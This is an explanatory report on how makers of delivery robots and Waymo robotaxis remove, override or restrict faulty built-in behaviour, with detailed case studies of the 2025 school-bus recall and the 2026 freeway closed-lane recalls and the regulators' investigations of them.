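# Removing built-in behaviour from deployed robots, and recalling them after faults

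## What built-in behaviour is, and the ways to change it

The makers of robots that work among the public, such as driverless taxis, sidewalk delivery robots and household robots, keep changing the software after the robots enter service. When a robot does something dangerous, its maker can update its software, keep it away from the places where the problem occurred, retrain its neural networks, take it back or scrap it. These measures differ in how much of the original behaviour they remove, and some may stop the dangerous behaviour without removing any of its causes.

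Base behaviour is what a robot does because of the code, rules, settings or trained weights it had when it entered service (weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). Residual behaviour is base behaviour that remains, active or dormant, after someone has tried to remove or override it. These narrower terms are better than "residual base programming", which engineers do not use and which wrongly suggests that a modern robot has a single program beneath everything else.

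Engineers can test for base and residual behaviour if they define a behaviour as a specific action in a specific situation, such as starting across the road against the signal, rather than as a general trait like carelessness at crossings. An engineer first runs the software the robot had on its first day through the situation. If the action appears, it is base behaviour; otherwise, something introduced it later, such as an update, a worn part or a human helper. After the fix, the engineer repeats the situation with variations, and if the action still appears, it is active residual behaviour. Finally, the engineer removes what the fix added, by switching off an extra check, restoring an old setting or lifting a restriction, but without reinstalling old code. If the action returns, it was dormant residual behaviour. The results apply only to the situations tested, and the procedure works only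 if the maker kept a copy of the original software.

### The layers of a delivery robot

Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual filing of a Californian company with more than 2,000 sidewalk delivery robots, describes the robots in enough detail to identify their main parts. The lowest layer is the hardware and its firmware, the software stored inside components such as motor controllers and sensors. The robots have a mechanical brake that stops them if power, electronics or computing fails, so this reaction doesn't need a working program.

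The layer above the firmware consists of rules that programmers wrote by hand. Serve's robots may cross a road only at junctions with signals, and only while the "walk" sign is lit. They must brake or stop when a pedestrian approaches from any direction. Maps and settings determine where a robot may go and how fast. NVIDIA, one of Serve's main suppliers, says on its *Robotics and Edge AI* page that Serve logs about a million miles of data a month and uses it to improve its high-definition maps, among other things. Trained networks identify sidewalk surfaces, doorways, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where moving objects will go.

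Human supervisors also follow the robots remotely by video and help at crossings or when a robot cannot get past something. One supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. Outside vendors, some with service centres abroad, supply part of this help. Supervisors' actions at crossings depend on their training and instructions, which a software update cannot change.

The layers depend on one another. The rule about the walk signal works only if a network recognises the signal, and even then the map may put the crossing in the wrong place. A bad action can therefore originate in any of several layers, and outsiders often cannot tell which. In late March 2026 a Serve robot and, soon afterwards, a robot from its competitor Coco Robotics drove through the glass of bus shelters in Chicago. Nobody was hurt, and Coco opened an internal investigation, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots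 shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Neither company had explained the cause when Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* appeared. Coco had announced a new camera-based positioning system less than two weeks earlier, and some people online suspected it, though there was no evidence of a link. A robot could break the glass because its network misses clear surfaces, its map omits the shelter, its position estimate is half a metre out or a supervisor gives it a bad command. Each fault needs a different repair, and repairing the wrong layer leaves the behaviour unchanged.

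Sometimes the fault lies in the system that sends robots out rather than in any single robot. On 31 August 2026 a cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk. The company blamed a "deployment error" that made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot may well have done exactly what its own software prescribes, in which case the dispatch system is what needs repair.

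### From a changed setting to the scrapyard

The table below lists the possible responses, ordered roughly by how much of the machine or its service the operator gives up. Fine-tuning and unlearning, which apply only to trained networks, share a row. Fine-tuning trains a network further on a smaller set of examples. Unlearning aims to remove one chosen behaviour and keep the rest, but researchers still dispute how completely it works.

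| Response | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting change | A value that existing code reads, such as top speed | All code and weights; the old value works again once someone restores it |
| Operating restriction | Where, when or in what conditions the robot works | The behaviour itself, if the robot meets the situation anyway |
| Code patch | The program lines behind a rule or function | Other code, the trained networks, and any machine that missed the update |
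| Added safety filter | The final command, which a separate check can block or replace | The part of the system that proposes the dangerous command |
| Fine-tuning or unlearning | Some or all of a network's weights | Much of what the network learned before, possibly including a weakened form of the behaviour |
| Retraining from scratch | Every weight in the network | The training data, network design and training goal, unless the maker changes those too |
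| Hardware replacement | A sensor, brake, computer or other part | Software that may behave the same way on the new part |
| Withdrawal | Whether the machines work at all | The machines and their software, ready to return |
| Destruction | The physical machine | Copies of its software on the maker's servers and in other machines |

A more severe change does not always remove a behaviour more thoroughly. Changing a setting can fix a fault permanently if the setting was its only cause, while a network retrained from scratch on the same recordings may learn the same habit again. The order of severity is also approximate, because a delivery company would much rather write a patch than lose access to a city centre.

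Operating restrictions are easy to mistake for repairs. The software in driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, could let a car slow down but then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and every affected vehicle had the changes by 20 April 2026. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, called the changes an interim remedy for up to 3,791 driving systems, listed the final remedy as still under development and required an amended report. The letter mentions no change to how the software responds to standing water, so the interim changes seem to have made the cars less likely to encounter a flood without improving how they handle one.

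A restriction can also come from outside the company. After incidents with delivery robots in Chicago, including some that injured people, part of the city became off limits to the robot companies, according to a Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *Дузина роботи блокираха тротоар в Чикаго след необичаен технически проблем*. The restriction does not change the software of robots operating outside that zone.

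### Deleted, outranked or no longer triggered

Suppose a delivery robot tends to cut across driveways in front of reversing cars. One team of engineers deletes the code that plans the short cut. Another team leaves that code in place and adds an emergency brake that overrides the planner. A third marks driveways on the map as areas to avoid, so the condition that triggers the code never arises. When tested with a reversing car, all three robots stay out of its way.

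These methods have different effects when something else goes wrong. The robot with the brake still plans the short cut, and will take it if a dirty sensor hides the car. The robot with the altered map will take it if a map update removes the marking. Deleting the code protects against both failures, though going back to an older software version would restore it.

Outranking is common in normal design and often sensible. If a remote supervisor mistakenly steers one of Serve's robots towards a collision, emergency braking overrides the command and stops the robot. The override does not improve the supervisor's judgement, and its protection depends on how well the robot's sensors work.

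Software engineers call code that nothing triggers dead or dormant code. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, a page of its software handbook, extends the definition to branches that cannot run "under current configuration". These branches are dangerous because configurations change, and the code could then run. NASA advises developers to remove dead or dormant code where they can, because it makes a system less stable and unexpected results more likely. It also tells them to check first that no other process uses the code, so deleting it carries a risk too.

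Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it in the router that sent its orders to market. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Power Peg could not recognise when it had filled an order, and traced this defect to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code to an earlier point in the sequence. In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code and to reuse the flag, a software switch, that had once activated it. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* reports, from the regulator's findings, that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers and no one noticed. On 1 August orders meant for the new code activated Power Peg instead. In 45 minutes the router sent out more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, according to Advisor.ca.

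Knight Capital deleted the old code from seven servers but missed the eighth. Code has to be deleted from each machine separately, and a fleet of 2,000 robots offers many more chances to miss one.

### Why ordinary tests miss the difference

An ordinary test puts the robot in a situation and checks what it does. The result is the same whether engineers have deleted the behaviour, outranked it or stopped triggering it. Repeating the test does not help. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate under those conditions is, with 95 per cent confidence, below roughly 3/*n*, so 300 clean passes put it under 1 per cent. That bound does not apply when the sensor is dirty or the map marking has gone, because no trial included those conditions.

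Engineers need access to the inside of the machine to tell the cases apart. They can log commands before the safety filter to see whether the planner still generates the short cut, and run a simulation without the filter to see what it was blocking. With hand-written code, they can also measure coverage, meaning which parts of the program ran during the tests. Aviation engineers do this under the software standard DO-178C. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that tests derived from the requirements check that the software does what it should, and coverage analysis then helps to reveal code that no input can reach. For much the same purpose, NASA recommends complete coverage in unit tests, which test small pieces of a program one at a time.

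Code coverage is much less useful for a neural network. A typical network runs almost the same arithmetic for every input, so a single camera image can execute nearly all the code. No separate lines of code produce a dangerous response, so an engineer can't find it by looking for unused lines or remove it by deleting them. The engineer can search for inputs that trigger the response, but if the search finds none, training may have erased the response or only made it rarer.

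### Recalls, and who owns the machines

For US vehicles, a recall is a formal safety action on products already in use. The remedy can be a software update, so a whole fleet of robotaxis can be recalled without any vehicle returning to a shop or factory. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles whose software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers. The fault had led to at least seven low-speed crashes, none with injuries. NBC Washington reported that Waymo had released the fix the previous November and that all the vehicles had it by late December. Federal law still required the recall, because a manufacturer must give notice of a safety defect even if it has already repaired it, so the recall added a public record but no further repair. Wireless fixes are now common enough that NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) counts the recalls that use them separately.

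How fast a remedy reaches the machines depends on who owns them. Waymo owned every vehicle in that recall, so it could update, restrict or park them all. Serve's robots go back to a depot each night, where staff can upgrade them. Central control spreads mistakes just as quickly, as the crowd of robots on the Chicago sidewalk showed. A car maker or the seller of a household robot has to reach thousands of separate owners, some of whom have moved house, sold the machine or thrown away the recall letter. According to NHTSA, 60 per cent of the vehicles that major light-vehicle makers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. Wireless updates should raise that share, and NHTSA officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that such updates can fix the fault in a growing number of recalls. But a machine keeps its old software if it is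 offline or its owner declines the update. Unless the maker kept some form of remote control, it can only ask owners to stop using the machines it has sold them.

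## Waymo and school buses: an old rule that an update brought out

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on while children were still getting on or off. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, all 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo sent its cars a software fix in November and filed a recall in December, but cameras on the buses kept recording violations. In at least one of them, a human helper had given the car a wrong answer, so the continued violations alone do not prove that the fix failed.

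Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer tells the regulator about a defect, its history and its remedy. The recall covered 3,067 of the company's fifth-generation automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. All of them had run software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before the fix, which began to go out on 5 November.

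### A rule about not holding up buses

Waymo had long ago given its cars features that stop them from delaying priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule makes sense in ordinary traffic, where a taxi should move if it is blocking a bus that is trying to leave its stop.

The August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then applied the old rule and drove the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour had appeared only with this release, although the features behind it were older.

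The table shows what a car that has stopped for a school bus does under each of the three versions of the software. Entries with "apparently" or "possibly" are inferences from Waymo's account.

| Step in the decision | Before the August release | After the August release | After the November hotfix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule against holding up priority vehicles exist? | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes; Waymo reported no deletion |
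| How does the software predict what others will do? | Old method | New method | Apparently the new method |
| Does it calculate that the car is in the way? | Apparently not | Sometimes | Possibly still sometimes |
| If so, which rule takes priority? | The conflict apparently does not arise | Moving out of the way | Staying still for the school bus |
| What does the car do? | Waits | Sometimes drives on | Waits, if it recognises the bus's signals |

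If Waymo's account is right, the rule that moved the car past a stopped school bus was already in the base software, and the update created a new situation in which it applied. Driving past the bus in this way was therefore not base behaviour, because the software from before August would have kept the car still.

Engineers who tested the two parts separately might have found nothing wrong with either. The rule still cleared the way for departing buses, and the new predictions may have been better on average. To find the fault, a tester had to test the complete software on encounters with a school bus that had its signals on, probably many times, because the car drove on in only some of them.

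### What the hotfix changed

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing stopped buses and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent patch outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Every affected car had the fix by the time the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December.

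NHTSA had begun its own investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA had only one media report, but it thought similar earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

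According to the recall report, the new software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo therefore described a change in the order of two rules, and did not say that it had deleted the older rule or gone back to the earlier prediction method. In the terms used earlier for the delivery robot at the driveway, the engineers outranked the rule and left it in the software.

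The instruction to stay still takes priority only when the software has identified a school bus and detected its flashing lights or stop arm. The reordering does not help if the software misses them or receives wrong information about them. The hotfix also contained what Waymo called "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which it did not describe, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any later improvement came from the reordering.

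### Austin's count

The best public record of what followed comes from the Austin Independent School District in Texas. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor screens the footage. The district's police then decide which cases are violations and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

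Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between the first day of school, 19 August, and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect in its recall report, all from between 25 September and 14 November, leaving at least seven of Austin's cases unexplained by the company. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May 2025, a count that begins three months before the August release. Waymo's cars were evidently also passing stopped buses for some other reason, which may have persisted after the hotfix.

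The timing of the rollout also caused a dispute. On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that it had made "certain software updates" to improve performance around school buses, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district replied on 20 November that its cameras had caught five more violations since that letter, and concluded that the updates were not working. But installation only began on 5 November, and the latest of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, three days before the last car received the hotfix, so the five violations may have involved cars that still had the old software. The violations do count against Waymo's letter if the district had reason to read it as an announcement that the problem was fixed.

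That excuse did not apply to the twentieth violation, on 1 December. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. He concluded that the changes "did not resolve the issue". Violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January 2026 brought the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district reported another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

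Before the hotfix was complete, Austin recorded 19 violations in about twelve and a half weeks, or 1.5 a week. Between 18 November and 14 January it reported six in just over eight weeks, or about 0.7 a week. The drop is consistent with Waymo's statement, in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. But it is weak evidence, because the numbers are small, the second period included the winter holidays and the number of Waymo cars in the city may have changed.

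### An afternoon with seven buses

In early December the district lent Waymo its car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that his staff had complied with every request, but that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards.

Waymo described the session as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". That suggests its engineers were studying how well the cars recognise the signals on different buses, which is a separate issue from the order of the two rules. Hafezizadeh had noticed that some cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, halting and then moving off, while others did not stop at all. The first behaviour matches the fault in the recall report, but the cars that did not stop may have failed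 to recognise the signals.

Four hours of testing with two cars could reveal a common fault but would probably miss a rare one. Suppose that a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in every thousand. In 100 independent approaches, testers would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, spoke of the fleet encountering thousands of school buses a week. A fault too rare to appear in the car park could still produce several violations a week across the country.

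### The car that stopped and asked

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened a case (HWY26FH007) on the Austin incidents on 23 January 2026. The NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the 12 January violation from video.

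At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. In this service, humans advise a driverless car from a distance, but the car still drives itself. While the car waited, another vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them crashed.

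To a bystander, this would have looked like the behaviour that the recall describes, in which a car stops for a school bus and sets off again too early. But the cause was different. The car stayed where it was until a person wrongly told it that there was no school bus with active signals, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software moved it to get out of the bus's way. The new order of the rules could not help after the wrong answer, because it applies only when the software treats the signals as on.

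The agent's mistake is only part of the explanation. The software asked the agent about a bus with flashing lights, in daylight and clear weather, because it could not settle the question itself. It then acted on a one-word answer while the stop arms were still in view. Better recognition might have made the question unnecessary, and a stricter design might have required a second opinion or made the car wait until the arms retracted. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer.

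### What a repeated violation proves

To judge the hotfix, investigators have to sort the later violations by cause. If a car recognised the signals but moved off because it calculated that it was in the way, the hotfix did not correct the original fault. If the software missed the lights or the stop arm, the car needs a different repair, perhaps new training for the network that recognises them. If a remote helper made the error, the remedy is better instructions, a better view of the scene or a limit on what the helper can authorise.

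A bus camera records only that a car went past. The evidence needed to tell these causes apart is in Waymo's logs, and NHTSA asked for it before the January incident. Its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), demanded the software version in each car at the time of each incident, the video of any remote assistance, and renderings of the car's planned path alongside the movements it had predicted for others. NHTSA also asked what criteria the software or a remote helper could use to let a car pass a stopped school bus, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the original software after each modification.

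The public evidence supports human error as a cause on 12 January but does not show what caused the other cases. Waymo's list of 12 related citations ends on 14 November, although the company filed the recall report nine days after the violation of 1 December. Either Waymo thought the December case had another cause or it had not yet finished examining it. The Independent described a video from 19 December in which a Waymo car slows without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. The original fault could have caused this, because it also affected cars that were still slowing down, but so could a failure to recognise the bus's signals.

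These distinctions matter little to the families at the bus stop. Waymo's cars were supposed to stop passing school buses, but they continued to do so. In that broader sense, the November update was inadequate even if the reordered rules worked every time.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall's remedy or scope was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces an earlier investigation, PE25013. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the opening document, reports that NHTSA said "a majority" of the incidents from PE25013 happened after 17 November 2025, the day the remedy was complete. The number is not public. NHTSA listed eight citations from the Austin district but marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

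NHTSA's count, in which most incidents came after the remedy, is surprising given the figures the school districts had released. By mid-November 2025, Austin had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta six. By late January, Austin had reported six more, and Atlanta's total had reached nine. NHTSA must have learned of many incidents that the districts had not announced by then, or counted them differently.

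The cars may also have improved a lot even if most of the incidents happened after the hotfix. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix was complete, and the query opened almost a year later. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout that year, the later ones could outnumber those from the faulty period even if the monthly rate had fallen by 80 per cent. To tell whether the cars improved, NHTSA needs to know how many times they met a stopped school bus in each period, and it asked Waymo for that figure in December 2025. Even a lower rate would not show that the hotfix fully worked if some of the later incidents had the original cause.

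NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because schools close for the summer and a car that illegally passes a bus in a district without cameras may never be cited. A long period without citations would be stronger evidence in Austin, where every bus has cameras.

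### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has defended its cars by comparing them with human drivers. Peña said that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The company also cites 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports these figures and mentions two independent analyses that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

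The crash figures cover all kinds of driving and do not measure how often a car passes a stopped school bus. Human drivers do it often. Austin's district had issued more than 7,000 violations by the time Waymo had received 24, and the other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger vehicles.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, conceded to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's share was "a small drop in the bucket". But Waymo had received two dozen violations, and he said that about 98 per cent of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second.

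Pickford's comparison is hard on Waymo because it sets one person's driving against a whole fleet's. A fleet that meets thousands of stopped buses a week would collect repeated citations even if each car drove better than the average person. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer measure. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company's report gave no rates for human drivers or its own cars. Pickford's figure does still expose a weakness in the company's defence. Waymo's cars share their software, so one correction should reach all of them, but the violations continued after the correction.

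### The request for a halt at school hours

Austin ISD (2025), the school district, demanded in a letter of 20 November 2025 that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in an e-mail from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped or planned to.

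Waymo's managers "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating", Sneed said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). When the company announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district repeated its request in January.

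The halt would have restricted Waymo's operations for a little over eight hours a day. The district's condition for lifting it was impossible to meet, because no driver, human or automated, can guarantee perfect obedience. If Waymo's cars illegally pass fewer school buses than human drivers do, shifting its passengers to human-driven cars could have increased violations overall.

Waymo refused to halt service during the hours the district requested, saying that its software fixes were enough, but violations soon weakened that claim. One had already happened on 1 December, before the company announced the recall, and the district reported five more by mid-January. A restriction on hours also has an advantage over a patch because it works even while the cause of the fault is in doubt. The incident on East Oltorf Street took place within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid, so a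 halt would have prevented it whatever the agent in Michigan answered.

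## Waymo and closed freeway lanes: a recalled fault that returned

Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026, after several drove into roadworks in Arizona and California. It changed the software, recalled 3,871 vehicles and let the cars return to freeways. By October they were entering closed lanes again. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred them from the state's freeways.

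### Thirteen entries on three dates

Waymo opened freeways to riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The software had not recognised the signs, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until it had made "operational mitigations" to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

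On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo reported two causes without specifying which applied to which car. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and in some cases it may have done both. For example, if a lorry brakes ahead and the coned-off lane beside it is empty, software that ranks the lorry as a much greater danger than the closed lane can steer the car through the cones.

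Elliot Slade was riding home from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée that month when their Waymo sped up in a construction zone and the police chased it. He told CBS News that the car eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo gave him three free rides.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. The pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, but service on ordinary streets continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

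The April measures therefore failed to keep the cars out of roadworks for even a month. They may still have solved the problem in Phoenix, because information about a scheduled closure can keep a car off a ramp. But a car already on the freeway has to react to the cones in front of it, perhaps while steering around something else.

The recall report does not link the defect to a particular software release. It covers systems produced from March 2022 to 19 May 2026, all of which are estimated to have the defect. Driving into closed lanes was therefore probably base behaviour in the cars that could use freeways, whereas the fault with school buses appeared only after an update.

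### What the June remedy changed

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without describing them. An amended version of 2 July lists six changes. The last column of the table is an inference from Waymo's descriptions.

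| Change | What it should do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Identify freeway construction zones more reliably | Sensors and networks that pick out signs, cones and barriers |
| Priority | Give construction zones more weight against other freeway hazards | Recognition of the zone, and a sensible choice when the other hazard is worse |
| Speed | Slow the car when it may be in a construction zone | At least some suspicion that it is in one |
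| Emergency vehicles | Improve the response to police and other authorised vehicles in a suspected zone | The same suspicion, and recognition of the vehicle |
| Planned closures | Identify scheduled construction zones and make entry less likely | Accurate and current information about closures |
| Remote assistance | Let distant staff do more to help a car that has entered a zone | A prompt request, and a correct answer |

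Recognising construction zones matters most, because the changes to priority, speed and emergency response take effect only once the software at least suspects one. They do not help if a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The operational change for planned closures gives some protection even then, but only if somebody has recorded the closure in time.

The new priorities, like the November hotfix for school buses, changed which of two concerns came first. Waymo could not delete the software's tendency to avoid hazards, because a car on a freeway needs it constantly. It also could not forbid entering closed lanes in every case, since a car about to hit a stopped vehicle may be right to swerve through the cones if nobody is working behind them. The engineers had to balance avoiding hazards against staying out of closed lanes, and a balance that suits one layout of cones and traffic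 may fail in another.

The changes to speed, emergency response and remote assistance limit the harm after a car has entered a construction zone. The software can slow the car when it "may be" in a zone, before the zone is confirmed. If the threshold for slowing is too low, the car risks being hit from behind when it brakes on an open freeway for a zone that isn't there. Remote assistance is slower, and a car at 60 mph travels about 270 metres in ten seconds, so a remote helper is more likely to get the car out of a construction zone than to keep it from entering.

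### When the cars went back

Sources differ on whether Waymo returned to freeways in June or July. According to the amended recall report, Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. But on 29 July, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and a day later Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the Bay Area would follow within days.

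The dates fit together if the cars returned to freeways in June but drove there without public passengers for the first five weeks, until paying riders in Phoenix were allowed back in July. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* quotes a Waymo spokesperson, Sandy Karp, as saying in July that the company was "welcoming riders on freeways again", and also mentions testing during the break.

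June is the right starting point for judging the remedy, because a car without a passenger can still hit a construction worker. The cars began returning four days before the last of them had the new software. Waymo may have limited the early trips to updated cars, but its report does not say.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo's next recall of its freeway software, 26E086, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes these figures from the recall documents and adds that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

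The spring recall described 13 entries in 38 days, and the autumn recall described 11 in 40. The count barely fell, but the rate per mile may have changed a lot, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had extended freeway service to Austin in September. It had also restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period, which would have lowered the earlier count.

The autumn count starts on 1 October, more than three months after the cars returned. If they had stayed out of closed lanes all summer, something may have changed around then, such as the software, the amount of roadwork or the number of freeway trips. Waymo could test whether the software was responsible by running its May, late June and October versions through simulations of the autumn closures. If all three enter the closed lane, the remedy did not remove the original behaviour. If only the October version does,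 a later update caused a regression, meaning a new fault or the return of an old one.

The best-known of the autumn incidents involved three cars that entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A DMV spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, dated it to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, placed it "last week", which would better fit the three entries on 9 November. However, KQED also placed an incident of 6 November in that week, so its wording is too loose to overrule a specific date. Most likely, the Burlingame entries were among the first eight, and three more cars entered closed lanes four days later. It is also possible that one of the dates is wrong and the two groups of three are the same, but Waymo's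 total is 11 in either case.

A smaller disagreement is whether the Burlingame cars entered the closure together. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that they entered on separate occasions, whereas the DMV treated the three entries as one incident. If the entries were separate, the first did not lead Waymo to keep the next car away.

On 6 November another Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which police cars slow the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. According to Rivers, the car tried to overtake and briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A traffic break closes a road without cones or signs, so better recognition of construction zones would not necessarily have helped.

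Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo attributed the recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo was less specific than in June, when it named recognition and priority, and its explanation does not establish whether the June changes failed or the cars met kinds of closure that those changes did not address. The new recall also refers to closed lanes rather than construction zones, possibly because police and road crews close lanes for other reasons.

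For now, Waymo's only remedy is an operating restriction that keeps the cars off freeways while it works on a repair.

### Floods and hand signals

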